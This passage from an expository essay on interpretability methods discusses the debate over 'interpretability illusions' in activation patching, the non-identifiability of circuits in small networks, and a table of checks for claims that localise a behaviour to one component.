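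By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream after the same layer reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model usually came to prefer the wrong name. Removing the least relevant part of the direction still left a reduction of 127.5%. The residual stream is a safer place to look because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position passes through it, so a signal can't bypass the patch as it bypasses the block in the example.

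The same idea may explain why editing works in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues found that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction in the MLP. When they removed the part of this direction that the write step cancels, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can thus open a dormant path whether or not the fact was stored there, though this isn't a problem for someone who only wants to change the fact.

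### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They think the directions reflect how networks spread information over many neurons, and argue that the test for an illusion can reject a good direction.

Their example is a three-neuron network that copies its input $x$. The activations are $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the third neuron carries the signal. Its direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this vector keeps only 20% of the effect, so the true direction looks like an illusion by the test's standard.

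The 20% figure depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues patch with vectors of length one, and if we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the patch keeps 100% of the effect. The objection still stands, though, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also keeps 100% after the same treatment. A network with one output has only one direction that affects its output, so the test can't separate the true direction from the misleading one in this network. The test does work in the two-neuron example, where removing the ineffective part leaves only the second neuron, and patching that neuron does nothing.

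Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The misleading direction reduced the preference by 46.7% but changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that nearly half the preference is a lot for one component when several contribute. Wu and colleagues also point out that each direction in the experiments on facts was fitted to a single pair. Such a direction may work only for that pair, in which case it can't represent anything general about how the model recalls facts.

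The two groups disagree more about the word "illusion" than about the location. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found a direction in the residual stream that changed the name in 70% of cases, close to the 74.8% in the original paper. In the MLP, the figure was again about 4%, and neither group thinks that the MLP holds the signal. Wu and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that write the signal. No single head in layer 8 gave a result above zero, and the best two together gave less than 20%. One direction can therefore carry a signal that many heads produce together.

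### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Even a correct intervention may be consistent with several explanations. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether circuits are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit.

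One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. When each circuit was run alone, with all other neurons and connections removed, 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. A search found an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates.

Several interpretations are possible partly because there are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These methods always give the same results but use different intermediate steps. The researchers searched the network for two candidate algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways in total. A fit was perfect if changing an intermediate step in the algorithm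 always had the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, presumably because fewer neurons were free. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final part alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

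These numbers partly reflect a lenient test. A circuit passes if it gives the right answers by itself, so adding a useless neuron to a valid circuit can produce another valid one. The test also doesn't measure completeness, so a circuit with only one of the two detectors would pass in the toy network with an OR.

Stricter tests won't always single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they ask why an explanation should be rejected in favour of a quite different one because it has one extra node. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. It is unknown whether language models have the same problem to the same degree, since they perform a great many tasks with the same neurons. But alternatives do occur in language models. In Yavuz's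 experiment with film questions, two groups of neurons with no member in common could often shift the same answer.

Localisation is still useful when a behaviour has two sufficient routes, because identifying both correctly describes where the behaviour is. But showing that a component can produce a behaviour does not show that the behaviour is located only there. How much this matters depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to warn users of likely hallucinations can use any of several correlated sets of neurons, but one who wants to remove a backdoor has to find every route, because any that remains may be enough to trigger it.

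### Checks for a claim about one component

Each check below would have exposed a problem in one of the cases above. But no list of checks can prove that an alternative doesn't exist, and the thresholds that Cavus and colleagues use are rules of thumb.

| Check | Problem it would expose |
|---|---|
| Look for close correlates outside the selected set, and intervene on them too | 19 of 22 hallucination neurons had such correlates, and nobody tested whether these had the same effect |
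| Repeat the selection with resampled data and another penalty | Repeated selections overlapped by only 0.45 to 0.69, and an L2 penalty picked mostly different neurons |
| Repeat the search with other datasets and wordings | No hallucination neuron appeared in all three sets, and the Eiffel Tower fact moved between layers 12, 16 and 20 |
| Test the effect directly against random components from the same layers | Random neurons came with more than half of the 2.4-point drop in accuracy |
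| Measure unrelated abilities after the intervention | General damage could explain a drop that small |
| Give the alternatives an equally well-trained intervention | Random attention heads looked useless until Wang and Veitch trained edits for them |
| Locate the behaviour in ordinary runs, without relying on where edits succeed | ROME could rewrite facts in almost any layer of GPT-J |
| When patching a direction, also patch the whole component, and remove whatever part of the direction has no effect on the output | The direction in GPT-2's MLP lost most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP had the opposite effect |
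| Ablate the component and see whether the behaviour survives | Many of the 85 XOR circuits could be sufficient without being necessary |
| Search for a second solution that excludes the component | The BioASQ and NQ-Open probes used entirely different neurons, yet both detected false biomedical answers |
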